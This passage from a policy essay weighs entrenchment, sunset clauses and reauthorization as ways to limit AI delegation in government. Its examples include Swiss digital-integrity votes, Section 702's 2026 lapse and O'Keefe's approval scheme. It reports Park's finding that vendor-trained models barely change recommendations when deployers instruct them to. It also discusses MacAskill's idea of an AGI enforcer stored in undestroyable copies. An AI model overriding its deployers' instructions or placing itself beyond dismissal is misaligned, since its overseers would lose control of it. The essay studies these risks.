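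The French rules would help some claimants in the benefits office. The system could not decide alone on claims that involve health data, so people with long medical histories would still have an officer at the last step. People with missing papers would have an officer on appeal. But the system's recommendations are what hurt people with long medical histories, and the rules on sole reliance don't cover recommendations, because an officer still signs the decision.

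### Digital integrity in the Swiss cantons

Several Swiss cantons have asked voters to add a right to "digital integrity" to their constitutions. Geneva was the first to adopt one, in 2023, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024). Neuchâtel followed on 24 November 2024, with 91.5% in favour (40,817 votes to 3,789). Turnout was 32.8%, by the official count in the Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel's *Rapport d'information du Conseil d'État au Grand Conseil* (2024).

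The new article, as set out in the 2024 decree of the cantonal parliament, the Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel, covers protection against abusive processing of personal data, security in the digital space, a life offline and a right to be forgotten. It doesn't mention judgment by a machine. The socialist group's draft of January 2023, also published by the Grand Conseil, came a little closer with a right not to be monitored, measured or analysed, but the final version left this out. The right to an offline life may still be of some use to benefit claimants. *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity* (The Swiss Times) reported before the vote that supporters wanted the administration to keep offering a human contact, though that person could explain a refusal without having had any part in it.

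A popular initiative gave Zurich's voters a chance to go further. Its text, published by the cantonal parliament, the Kantonsrat Zürich, listed six rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine. According to the record of the parliamentary debate, the cantonal government objected that existing fundamental rights were sufficient and that a cantonal right would raise false expectations, because relations between private parties are a federal matter. The parliament's committee unanimously advised rejecting the initiative, though a majority of its members wanted a counter-proposal that took up some of the demands.

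The wording was also too absolute for most members of parliament. *Bericht aus dem Kantonsrat* (2025), a report by the centrist party Die Mitte, explains that the wording would have left no room for legitimate competing interests. For example, an absolute right to be forgotten could prevent the canton from archiving records of the state's actions. The parliament rejected the initiative and adopted the counter-proposal.

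The voters rejected both on 30 November 2025, according to the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025). They had to accept or reject six rights together, and some may have disliked only one, so the result doesn't show that they wanted machines to judge them. But the comparison with Neuchâtel suggests some caution about large majorities for digital rights, because a 91.5% vote for a text that never mentions automated decisions is weak evidence of support for limiting them.

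A limit that won such a vote would also be only weakly entrenched. In a Swiss canton, removing a constitutional right takes another popular vote, but only an ordinary majority of those voting. The three groups could still remove their ban through three popular votes, with two groups outvoting the third each time.

### Getting around a supermajority

Limits on automated decisions are too recent to show how long entrenchment lasts, but older limits on other subjects give some idea. The South Africa Act of 1909 protected the voting rights of some Coloured citizens (the official term at the time for people of mixed descent) in the Cape Province. Removing those rights required a two-thirds majority of both houses of parliament sitting together. In the 1950s the government lacked that majority, so it restructured the Senate, filled it with supporters, and then had enough votes to remove the rights.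 The entrenching clause had not stopped the government from choosing many of the people who would vote on the change.

Germany's *debt brake* is a limit on government borrowing that parliament put into the constitution in 2009. Changing it requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In March 2025 both chambers reached that majority and exempted defence spending above 1% of national output. The outgoing lower house voted on the change, although voters had elected a new one in February.

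The two cases are very different morally, and the German one isn't clearly a failure. A supermajority rule exists to allow change when agreement is broad, and this one held for about sixteen years before the exemption. But both governments benefited from who was sitting at the time of the vote. The German case also shows that exceptions can narrow a rule while it stays in the constitution. A benefits office could likewise keep its 30% cap but exempt renewals, then small claims, then claims from people under 25.

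An entrenched limit on AI delegation would therefore need to cover more than the 30% figure. The drafters would also have to fix who votes on the limit, which claims count towards the 30%, and what it means for the system to "decide" a claim. That last definition is the hardest to get right.

### Signing and deciding

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal has the right to choose between projects, but an agent may know more about them. If the principal knows which project suits her best, she picks it. If only the agent knows the projects' payoffs, she accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it better than a blind guess. If the principal learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability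 *e*, the agent effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose a benefits officer needs 40 minutes to form her own view of a claim. If she has an average of four minutes per file, she can do this for at most one file in ten, and only by signing the other nine unread. So *E* is at most 0.1. The system always makes a recommendation, so *e* is 1, and it effectively decides at least 90% of claims. The office still complies with its 30% cap because the system formally decides none. If the caseload doubles and staffing stays the same, the system's share rises to at least 95% without any vote.

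Better systems can make this worse because their errors take longer to find. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, an officer who reads every file properly spends about 33 hours for each error she finds. Her manager may reasonably ask whether that is a good use of her time. She may also stop looking for errors, particularly if her backlog gets more attention than the errors she finds. Human control can become nominal in this way without anyone breaking a rule.

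French officials saw this problem before the 2018 law. A question in the Assemblée nationale cited a report's recommendation that human intervention should be real and not merely formal, since otherwise the ban on purely automated decisions would have no effect. Critics in France have since asked how much humans contribute to decisions that the administration calls only "partially automated". The 2018 ruling is open to a similar doubt. If a system revises its own rules every night and an official approves the revisions every morning, she has validated them in a sense, but whether she has control depends on what she could find out before approving them.

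The company that sells the system may also gain real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that an AI system that proposes options and frames trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the formal right to sign off. Vendors also train their models towards values they choose, and buyers can't undo this training with instructions. Park used 20 hypothetical two-option dilemmas to test whether models would switch their recommendations when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. A version of Meta's Llama model with the vendor's value training switched much less readily than the version without it. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

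The scenarios were invented, and for the commercial models Park could only infer the cause, because nobody outside the companies can compare versions from before and after training. But the finding matters for a council that believes it sets benefits policy. The council might instruct the system to give claimants with missing papers the benefit of the doubt, and the recommendations might barely change. Officers with four minutes per file would then sign those recommendations too.

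A limit could instead be written around real authority, for example by setting a minimum reading time or requiring officers to decide a random sample of claims before they see the recommendation. If officers' decisions match the recommendation 99% of the time when they see it first and 85% of the time when they don't, the 14-point gap roughly measures how much the system influences them. Such rules are harder to entrench than a number, because the right reading time today may be wrong in ten years.

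### When the rule is a mistake

Entrenchment can protect bad rules as well as good ones. The Corwin Amendment, proposed on the eve of the American Civil War, would have barred Congress from interfering with slavery. It never took effect, but its supporters were trying to use the same method that others have used to protect the right to vote.

An outdated limit on AI would also do harm, though less. Suppose the office handles 100,000 valid claims a year, officers wrongly refuse 4% of them, and a new system wrongly refuses 2%. Under the 30% cap, officers wrongly refuse 2,800 people and the system wrongly refuses 600, for a total of 3,400. Without the cap, the system could decide every claim and the total would be 2,000. Each year the outdated cap stays in place, 1,400 more people are wrongly refused housing benefit, at least until they appeal.

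A mistaken limit is easier to undo than mistaken automation because the officers are still there, which is a reason to err on the side of a limit. But this argument depends on being able to lift the limit once the evidence is available, and the stronger forms of entrenchment prevent that. An unamendable 30% cap would harm 1,400 people a year indefinitely.

### An AI system as the crew

The philosopher William MacAskill has described how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can, could make a rule permanent in practice. Decision-makers would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so. They would keep copies in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the original could be reloaded from storage to check that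 they still had the same goal. It would be as if the American founders were still available to give final rulings on what their constitution meant.

MacAskill presents this as one of several ways that choices made in the coming decades might have extremely persistent effects. He isn't very confident it will happen, but thinks it likely enough that people should try to influence what such institutions would enforce.

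An AI enforcer appeals to people who want to limit delegation because, if well designed, it could keep a council to its commitment without being subject to the council's budget pressures. Park's experiments give some support to the idea that training can make a model hold to a position under pressure, but in those experiments the vendor had chosen the position. A council that bought its enforcer from the company that supplies its claims system would be relying on a company with an interest in more delegation to enforce the limits.

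How much this would delegate depends on what the enforcer does. A program that counts automated decisions and alerts the council when they pass 30% takes over hardly any decisions from people. But a count is of little use against nominal control, because somebody has to judge whether an officer really considered a file. Waldron's objection that judges, unlike the crew, must use their own judgment would apply to an AI system in that role as well. If the system's finding is final, the society has delegated to it a decision about the limits of automation that inspectors and courts now make.

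The society would also have to decide who could dismiss the enforcer. If a simple majority can, two of the three groups will switch it off and then lift the ban. If nobody can, the society can't take back the delegation, and any mistake in the original rule will last as long as the enforcer does. Requiring a supermajority would avoid both extremes, but it brings back the difficulty of finding a threshold that stops bad changes and lets good ones through. The society would also have to keep enough inspectors and judges trained and practiced to take over the enforcer's work if it were dismissed.

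## Sunset clauses on delegated powers

An entrenched rule stays in force until enough people agree to change it. A sunset clause changes the default so that a power ends if nobody acts, but it doesn't change anyone's voting rights.

The default matters most where several bodies have to agree. Suppose changing the benefits office's rules requires both the council and the mayor to agree, and each has an independent 0.7 probability of favouring automation. If the office's authority to automate is permanent, it ends only when both want it to end, so it survives with a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If it expires unless both renew it, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A real council and mayor share voters and talk to each other, so the gap would be smaller. Still, whenever they disagree, the office keeps its authority under a permanent law and loses it under a sunset clause.

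The clause changes much less for a single majority that turns up and votes. If the authority for each of the three steps expires separately, two groups will renew each one over the objection of the third, and the office will carry on as before. If all three expire on the same day and the council can only renew them together, everyone is at −1, so renewal fails 3–0 and the officers get their work back. A common expiry date can therefore force a vote on the whole package, which nobody held at the start. The council would also have to rule out renewing one step alone, because sorting would still pass 2–1.

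A sunset clause also helps when automation grows in steps too small to notice, because each renewal vote covers a change large enough to see. If the system's share grows by a tenth of a percentage point a week, it grows by 10.4 points in two years, so a council that votes every two years might be comparing 41.3% with 51.7%. Going from no automation to full automation would take about ten such votes, though each might pass.

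### When a limit expires

Legislatures also put expiry dates on limits, and then inaction removes a protection.

| | Sunset on a power | Sunset on a limit |
|---|---|---|
| What expires | The office's authority to automate | The ban on automation |
| If nobody acts | Officers decide claims again | The system may decide claims |
| Who needs a majority | Supporters of automation | Supporters of the ban |

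An expiry date can cancel entrenchment. Suppose lifting the ban on sorting takes a unanimous vote, but the ban ends after five years unless a simple majority renews it. The two groups that want sorting can't lift the ban early, but they can vote against renewal in the fifth year and win 2–1.

New START, a recent example from nuclear arms control, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five years. In 2021 the two governments extended it to 5 February 2026, the latest date it allowed. Relations had collapsed by then, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Keeping a binding cap would have required a new agreement between governments that agreed on very little. After the treaty expired, either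 government could still keep to 1,550 warheads voluntarily.

There are good reasons to let some limits expire. The outdated 30% cap in the benefits office led to 1,400 extra wrongful refusals a year, which an expiry date would have stopped. But a council worried about outdated limits could instead set a deadline for voting on the cap, and keep the cap in place if no vote happens. This schedules a review without letting anyone remove the cap by delaying the vote.

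### Two centuries of paying for an army

The US Constitution contains an early example of a sunset clause on a power. Congress may raise and support armies, but may not appropriate money for them for more than two years at a time. The Constitution sets no such limit for the navy, which seemed less likely to threaten liberty at home.

Critics of the draft constitution feared a standing army in peacetime, and many wanted to ban one. Alexander Hamilton answered them in *Federalist* No. 26 (1787). He wrote that the two-year cap on army appropriations would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and declare its view "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". The opposition party would have every reason to warn the public. He also argued that an army big enough to be dangerous could be built only by "progressive augmentations", so anyone plotting to build one would need the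 cooperation of several Congresses in a row.

Hamilton was thus already worried about an end state reached in steps, and he expected regular votes to expose it. Congress has since paid for an army for more than two centuries, usually one year at a time. Counting the votes doesn't show whether Congress repeatedly consented or just acted out of habit, because a legislature would have kept an army whether it weighed the question carefully every time or never thought about it. It is more useful to look at whether the votes changed anything.

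The army had about a million soldiers when the Civil War ended in 1865 and fewer than 60,000 two years later. In March 1877 Congress adjourned without passing an army appropriation because House Democrats wanted to stop the president from using troops to support Republican state governments in the South. The army kept operating, with soldiers serving without pay from July until a special session approved the money in November. The refusal led to a lasting limit on the army's role, because the army bill of 1878 included the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce domestic law.

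The modern votes look more like habit, at least on whether to have an army. When Congress can't agree on a budget, it often passes a continuing resolution, which broadly extends the previous year's funding. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that the risk of a year-long resolution for the Pentagon had risen. Such a resolution satisfies the two-year rule but falls well short of the fresh decision Hamilton had in mind.

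Government lawyers have also narrowed the clause. In 1904 the Solicitor General advised that it covers only money to "raise and support" an army in the strict sense, not the equipment an army uses. The Attorney General relied on this in 1948 to let Congress fund military aircraft with no time limit. The cap therefore applies to soldiers' pay but not to much of the army's equipment, which has become a much larger part of military power since 1787. A benefits office whose authority to automate expires every two years could try the same argument. If its lawyers classify a ten-year software contract as equipment, the council may find that it has already paid for eight years it has not approved.

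### What happens when legislatures review agencies

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general state sunset law, which set expiry dates for whole agencies. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) counted 36 states that adopted such laws within about five years. By the time he wrote, roughly a third of those states had repealed their laws or stopped using them. Reviewing agencies took a lot of legislators' time, and few important agencies disappeared.

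Texas has run sunset reviews of its state agencies since 1977. A Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, reviews most agencies about every twelve years, and an agency shuts down unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. By the commission's own count, the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and around 50 more by moving their functions elsewhere. The commission has carried out several hundred reviews, so complete abolition is rare.

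Sunset reviews may be effective even if they abolish few agencies. An agency that expects a review may fix its problems first, and the legislature usually rewrites an agency's rules when it renews the agency. Most state agencies also do something useful, so a careful reviewer would keep most of them. Still, the low abolition rate makes it unlikely that a sunset clause will often end an automated function already in use, particularly if the people who used to do the work have left.

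Even in Texas, expiry doesn't always follow from a considered judgment. In 2019 the legislature failed to pass a bill continuing the state board that licenses plumbers, after the two chambers disagreed about reorganizing it. Under the legislature's own rule, that inaction would have ended the board's power. Within weeks, the governor bypassed the rule with an executive order that kept the board running until 2021, citing the need for plumbers after Hurricane Harvey.

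### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a fuller test, because Congress renewed it repeatedly and then let it run out. It let intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification setting out how agencies would choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they had collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, could approve it for up to a year.

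The court approved procedures and left the choice of individual targets to the agencies. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news site's account of the lapse. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. These warrantless searches have caused most of the controversy.

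Congress first granted the power in August 2007, in a temporary law that lasted 180 days and expired in February 2008. Section 702 followed in July 2008 with its own expiry date. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018, 2023 and 2024, setting a new expiry date each time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) records.

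Congress amended the law mainly at these renewals, both tightening and loosening it. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, but it also added drug trafficking to the program's purposes and widened the range of companies the government could compel. The House rejected one amendment on a 212–212 tie. Baker (2026), who supports the program, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the amendment would have crippled the program.

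FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law doesn't fully explain the decline, since it partly codified approval procedures the FBI was already using. The approaching deadline may also have contributed.

One of these limits had its own sunset. The 2024 law required the FBI to audit every search that used an American's details, but only for two years or until the Attorney General certified that the FBI had an internal process for these audits. This safeguard could therefore end at a different time from the power it limited.

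### How the deadline passed

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to renew it for 18 months without changes, while members of both parties wanted to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data. After a five-year renewal failed, Congress extended the deadline by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026) and then again to 12 June. Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports the two votes on a longer renewal, and Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports the final one.

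| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Extend to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | House: renew to April 2029, with a ban on a central bank digital currency | Passed 235–191 |
| Late April | Extend to 12 June | Passed |
| 5 June | Senate: take up the House bill | Failed 47–52 |
| 11 June | House: another short extension | Failed 198–218 |
| 12 June | No action | Section 702 lapsed |

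The last House vote did not follow party lines exactly. Seven Democrats voted for the extension, 19 Republicans voted against it, and 15 members did not vote. The extension would have had a majority if 11 members had changed sides.

Members who voted no in the 198–218 vote had different reasons. Some objected to warrantless searches. Many Democrats, including longstanding supporters of the program, objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The House Democratic leader said negotiations could resume in good faith only if Trump reversed the choice. The vote therefore does not show that the House decided the government should not have this power. When a power lapses because people oppose renewal for different reasons, the lapse shows no more consent than a renewal out of habit.

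### Collection after the lapse

Supporters of Section 702 had predicted serious harm if it lapsed. Before the April deadline, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in a fact sheet that losing it "would severely damage national security". The day before the lapse, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that failing to extend it "could be fatal", California Insider reported.

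Collection continued after the 2008 law lapsed because a transitional provision keeps existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had approved new certifications on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), which allowed collection for 278 days after the lapse. Companies that refused to comply risked fines of at least $250,000 a day, and the provision preserved protection from lawsuits for those that complied. The Brennan Center wants a warrant requirement and had an interest in playing down the danger of a lapse, but the Congressional Research Service reads the provision the same way.

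Himes was not quite right that nobody had ever tested this in court. When the predecessor law expired in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey a directive, and the surveillance court ruled that similar wording kept the directive in force. An appeals court upheld the decision but did not discuss whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. There was some legal risk in June 2026, but much less than the speeches suggested.

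According to Banner and Backbone, The Intercept reported that Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Clayton still asked for a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply. Opponents can fairly cite his testimony against the June warnings. But the transitional provision let the agencies keep the power after the lapse, so the sunset clause did not test whether the country could do without it.

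It also removed the pressure to decide. A month after the lapse, Roll Call (2026) found Congress in no hurry to act. When a lapse changes little for nine months, supporters have time to try again before opponents have gained much from it.

Some transition is sensible, since an abrupt stop can hurt people who depend on a service, but a long transition weakens the sunset. Suppose the benefits office's authority to automate ends on 30 June, while annual licences for particular systems stay valid until they expire. If the office renews every licence on 29 June, it can keep automating for almost another year. A council could prevent this by letting the system finish only the claims it has already received when the authority ends. If a claim takes eight weeks, automation would end eight weeks after the authority does, provided the office still has officers who can take over.

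The lapse also removed some protection. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) reports that the sunset covered all of Title VII, the part of the act that includes Section 702 and the rules on surveillance of Americans abroad. Section 704, one of those rules, required a court order before agencies could target an American abroad by methods used outside the country. Before 2008, the Attorney General's approval had been enough. Congress had put the power and the limit under the same expiry date, so anyone who voted to let the power lapse was also voting to end the limit. A law automating an office's work could easily have the same flaw if the section authorizing the system and the section guaranteeing an appeal to an officer expire together while the licences remain in force.

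### What people ask for in return

A deadline gives bargaining power to anyone whose vote is needed to meet it. According to Grayer's *FISA* (2026), conservative Republicans withheld their votes on renewal in April until the Speaker attached an unrelated measure, a ban on a central bank digital currency. Others wanted to attach the SAVE Act, a bill on proof of citizenship for voters. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026) reported that Trump tied renewal to an election bill, although he had been urging Congress to extend the law.

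The dispute over appointments had the same effect for a while. Trump nominated Clayton on the day of the failed House vote. Sledge (2026) reported in *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum* that Senate Democrats thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal before Trump paused the nomination.

The digital-currency ban is unrelated to the power being renewed, but the objection to Pulte is harder to dismiss on that ground. The Director of National Intelligence helps to write the certifications, and Himes compared giving Pulte access to Americans' data to putting a machine gun in the hands of a five-year-old. It is reasonable to consider who will exercise a power when deciding whether to renew it. Hamilton praised the army clause for preventing Congress from giving the executive permanent funds, even if Congress was foolish enough to want to.

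State sunset laws have produced similar bargains. In 2017 the Texas legislature needed to pass a routine bill to keep several agencies from expiring, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state senate, held the bill back to force a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The session took place and the legislature kept the medical board, but the dispute had nothing to do with whether Texas should license doctors.

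Using sunset clauses widely would put useful changes at risk. Record collection, which brought the three groups a net gain of 5, would need renewing along with the harmful steps. Every few years, a councillor who wanted a new swimming pool could threaten to block that renewal unless the pool was approved. Longer terms would make such opportunities less frequent, but they would also give the office more time between votes to dismiss its officers.

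### Renewal inside the defence bill

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and would take over in January, which gave supporters of Section 702 a new deadline. Himes, a Democrat who supports the program, told Republicans that a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702". The outgoing Congress could still renew the existing version, much as Germany's outgoing lower house had changed the debt brake in 2025.

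Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought Congress could renew Section 702 before the end of the year only by attaching renewal to a larger bill. The obvious candidate was the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year and had already used to extend Section 702 in 2023. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion essay by Locke Step, quotes the Republican senator Mike Rounds on the appeal of this approach: "We don't have two weeks to work just on FISA".

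Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter in which the campaign group and 26 others asked congressional leaders not to add the renewal of Section 702 to the defence bill. If it were added, members who wanted a warrant requirement would have no separate vote on it and could object only by voting against the whole bill. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed adding the renewal. In early December negotiators were still working on the bill, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Section 702 had still not been renewed.

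A separate bill would not have guaranteed a vote on warrants either, since the House had debated its April renewal under a rule that allowed no amendments. Members also lacked some of the information they needed. In March the surveillance court had objected to how analysts were searching for Americans' messages, and the government missed a September deadline to declassify the opinion. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, suggested that the opinion could strengthen the case for reform. Even when a sunset clause forces a vote by a set date, it can't make the government release the evidence beforehand.

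Still, a separate vote would have recorded how many members wanted to renew the power. In a combined vote, members can renew it unanimously even if none of them want to. Suppose the authority for all three steps in the benefits office is about to expire, and the council attaches its renewal to the annual budget. The budget is worth +5 to each group, since the office can't pay benefits without it. The three steps together are worth −1 to each group.

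| Bill | Each group's gain, compared with no bill | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal alone | −1 | fails 3–0 |
| Budget alone | +5 | passes 3–0 |
| Budget with renewal | +4 | passes 3–0 |

All three groups would rather have the budget alone, but if they must choose between the combined bill and no budget, they all vote for the combined bill. Whoever drafts the bill therefore makes the decision. The minutes record unanimous support for an automated office that all three groups would have voted down on its own.

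Most American state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, which can prevent some combinations of this kind, but the federal Constitution has no such rule. The council could require a separate vote on every renewal, but if this is an ordinary rule of procedure, a simple majority can waive it whenever the budget is late.

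## Mandatory reauthorization of automated functions

Mandatory reauthorization depends on describing an automated function precisely enough that someone can tell when it has changed. Each time Congress renewed Section 702, its members could read the text they were renewing. A council that renews an automated function has a harder job, because the system may have changed since the last vote even if the authorizing text has not. The vendor may have replaced the model, or managers may have started using a score meant for sorting claims to decide which claimants to investigate.

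### What the council approves

The simplest approval would allow the benefits office to "use software to decide claims", which would cover any system it ever bought. Many American agencies work under laws this broad. In *Delegation and Time* (2019), the law professors Adler and Walker argue that agencies come to rely on a broad power decades after Congress granted it, for actions that the original Congress never considered and the current one might not support. Their examples include the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to regulate climate change under old clean-air law. They want Congress to renew and update such laws regularly. With AI the problem can arise much faster, since a vendor may replace its model several times between elections.

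A narrower approval would specify the model, its permitted uses, who may operate it, and which modifications the office may make without asking again. The modifications are the hardest to specify. Suppose the council allows routine updates, and the vendor issues one a month, each changing the result for one claim in 100. Nobody would call a council vote over one such update, but if each affects different claims, 24% of claims will come out differently by the time the council votes again two years later.

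The office could run every new version on a fixed set of test claims. It would have to compare the results with those of the version the council approved, because comparing them with last month's version would never show more than a 1% change. If the council required a new vote once more than 5% of results differed, the sixth update would trigger one.

When officers have less time for each file, they leave more of the decisions to the system, even if the software hasn't changed. Reauthorization would therefore need to cover working conditions as well as the software.

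### A statute for each deployment

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed an approval process of this kind for the US federal government in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (May 2026), published during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense. His main concern is presidential abuse of power. Soldiers and civil servants have reasons to resist unlawful orders, including their own values, their duty to obey the law and their fear of prosecution. But developers could build AI systems that always obey, and a single system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

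The Senate confirms the heads of departments but leaves most other staff to the executive, since it could not possibly vet them all. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, O'Keefe argues, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. His process would work as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which are government functions where AI could seriously threaten the constitutional order and where remedies after the fact are limited. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
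2. A statute prohibits AI in these functions by default. It exempts testing and development, so that agencies have something to show Congress, and may exempt narrow systems that are unlikely to displace many civil servants.
3. The president submits a detailed proposal for one deployment. It describes the models, safeguards and test results, and sets out who may use the system, for what purposes, and with what modifications. Security fixes might be allowed, for example, while adapting the system to riskier uses might not.
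4. After negotiations, Congress can approve the deployment, with any amendments, through an ordinary statute. The prohibition still applies to every other system.
5. Congress can attach conditions. In particularly risky cases it might add a sunset clause or demanding reporting duties, or provide that breaching any safeguard voids the approval.
6. Federal employees who willfully violate the prohibition face civil and criminal penalties, as do vendors who willfully help them.

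O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines records from many agencies with purchased data and camera footage to look for possible crimes. It also obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It might find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. But a malicious government could also use it to investigate its opponents and ignore its allies, and the defendants would struggle to prove in court that prosecutors had singled them out.

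General rules alone may not be enough to prevent this. O'Keefe has argued elsewhere that government AI should be designed to follow the law, but he thinks that laws will always have gaps and that clever systems will be good at finding them. Congress can't define good character in a statute, but it can ask about a particular system's past conduct, as senators do with a nominee. Judging a finished system is probably easier than foreseeing every design choice, though a system may behave better in tests than in use.

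The benefits office would probably fall outside this process. A claimant who is wrongly refused can appeal, and O'Keefe would exempt the work of many agencies because too broad a list of protected uses could make the government less able to do its job. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to prevent political repression, but a society could still delegate most everyday decisions to AI systems without Congress approving any of them.

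### Gridlock and later Congresses

O'Keefe thinks the strongest objection is that Congress is too divided and has too little expertise for this work, so useful systems would wait for years. He replies that he finds it hard to see how automating the executive branch could avoid disaster without more aggressive oversight by Congress. As precedent, he notes that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations.

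To supply the missing expertise, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared nonpartisan staff. They would run their own evaluations, check those done by others, and let members try prototypes. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it. O'Keefe admits that the new office is "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

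He replies that gridlock is worth accepting. Under a default prohibition, people keep doing the work if Congress can't agree. But once a system has permanent approval, gridlock protects it, just as disagreement between the council and the mayor protected the office's permanent authority. If the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 0.7 probability of favouring a system, the probability that they approve it is about 0.34. If the odds are the same some years later, a permanent approval has about a 0.97 probability of surviving, while an expired one has about a 0.34 probability of being renewed.

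Real politics is less extreme, because one party often controls all three. Still, a Congress that finds it hard to approve a system will also find it hard to withdraw its approval. O'Keefe treats sunset clauses as an option for risky deployments, but they may do more than any other part of his scheme to preserve Congress's control after the first vote.

He also concedes that Congress can't dictate the scope of its later approvals, because the process would rest on statutes. A future Congress could authorize "any system the Attorney General considers suitable" in one sentence, which would make the detailed proposals unnecessary. Another weakness is that the federal prosecutors who would bring criminal charges over an illegal deployment work for the same executive branch that deployed the system.

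### Reviewers who know less than the vendor

Councillors who vote on reauthorizing an automated benefits system will usually understand it less well than the company selling it. Courts have a similar problem when they review expert agencies. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that a court that can't judge whether an agency's decision was correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests similar checks for AI systems that help govern AI, along with limited purposes, public comment and some decisions reserved for humans.

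A council could use these checks at renewal, for example by asking whether the office had investigated a sample of refusals and responded to claimants' comments on them. The requirement to give true reasons is harder to apply, because an AI system can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its result. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, will eventually give better assurance about AI systems than anyone can get about human officials, but a council can't count on having that in time for a vote next spring.

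The council also has to decide what counts as a good enough result. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* recommends sunset clauses for AI regulations, so that rules which slow progress don't last forever. His aim is roughly the opposite of limiting delegation, but the design questions are the same. Lawmakers have to choose the length of the trial period, the criteria for judging it, the majority needed to continue, and whether renewal starts another trial or makes the measure permanent. Frazier warns that lawmakers sometimes win over opponents by promising a review, and that the measure then becomes permanent after an evaluation that left out critical information. He suggests that university centres for AI law could act as independent evaluators.

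He also proposes "sunrise clauses", under which a regulation takes effect only after the regulator has shown it can enforce the rule. The council could adapt this by letting the office automate a function only after an outside evaluator has the staff and data to assess it. Otherwise the first renewal vote may take place before anyone has evaluated the automated function.

Past reviews of federal regulations had mixed results. Frazier reports that nine agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of them. The 90% figure includes clarifications, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Frazier concludes that the same duty to review can produce very different outcomes under different administrations.

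### After a refusal

A vote on renewal is meaningful only if the council knows what will happen if it votes no. Adler and Walker describe several American programs and agencies whose authorizations expire, and the consequences of expiration differ greatly among them.

| Program or agency | What happens on expiry | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | It takes on no new business but manages its existing commitments | Lapsed for five months in 2015, then renewed with reforms |
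| Drug regulator's user fees | The fees stop, and so does the pay of staff they fund | Renewed every five years |
| Farm Bill | Many provisions eventually revert to Depression-era law | Renewed, sometimes after a lapse |
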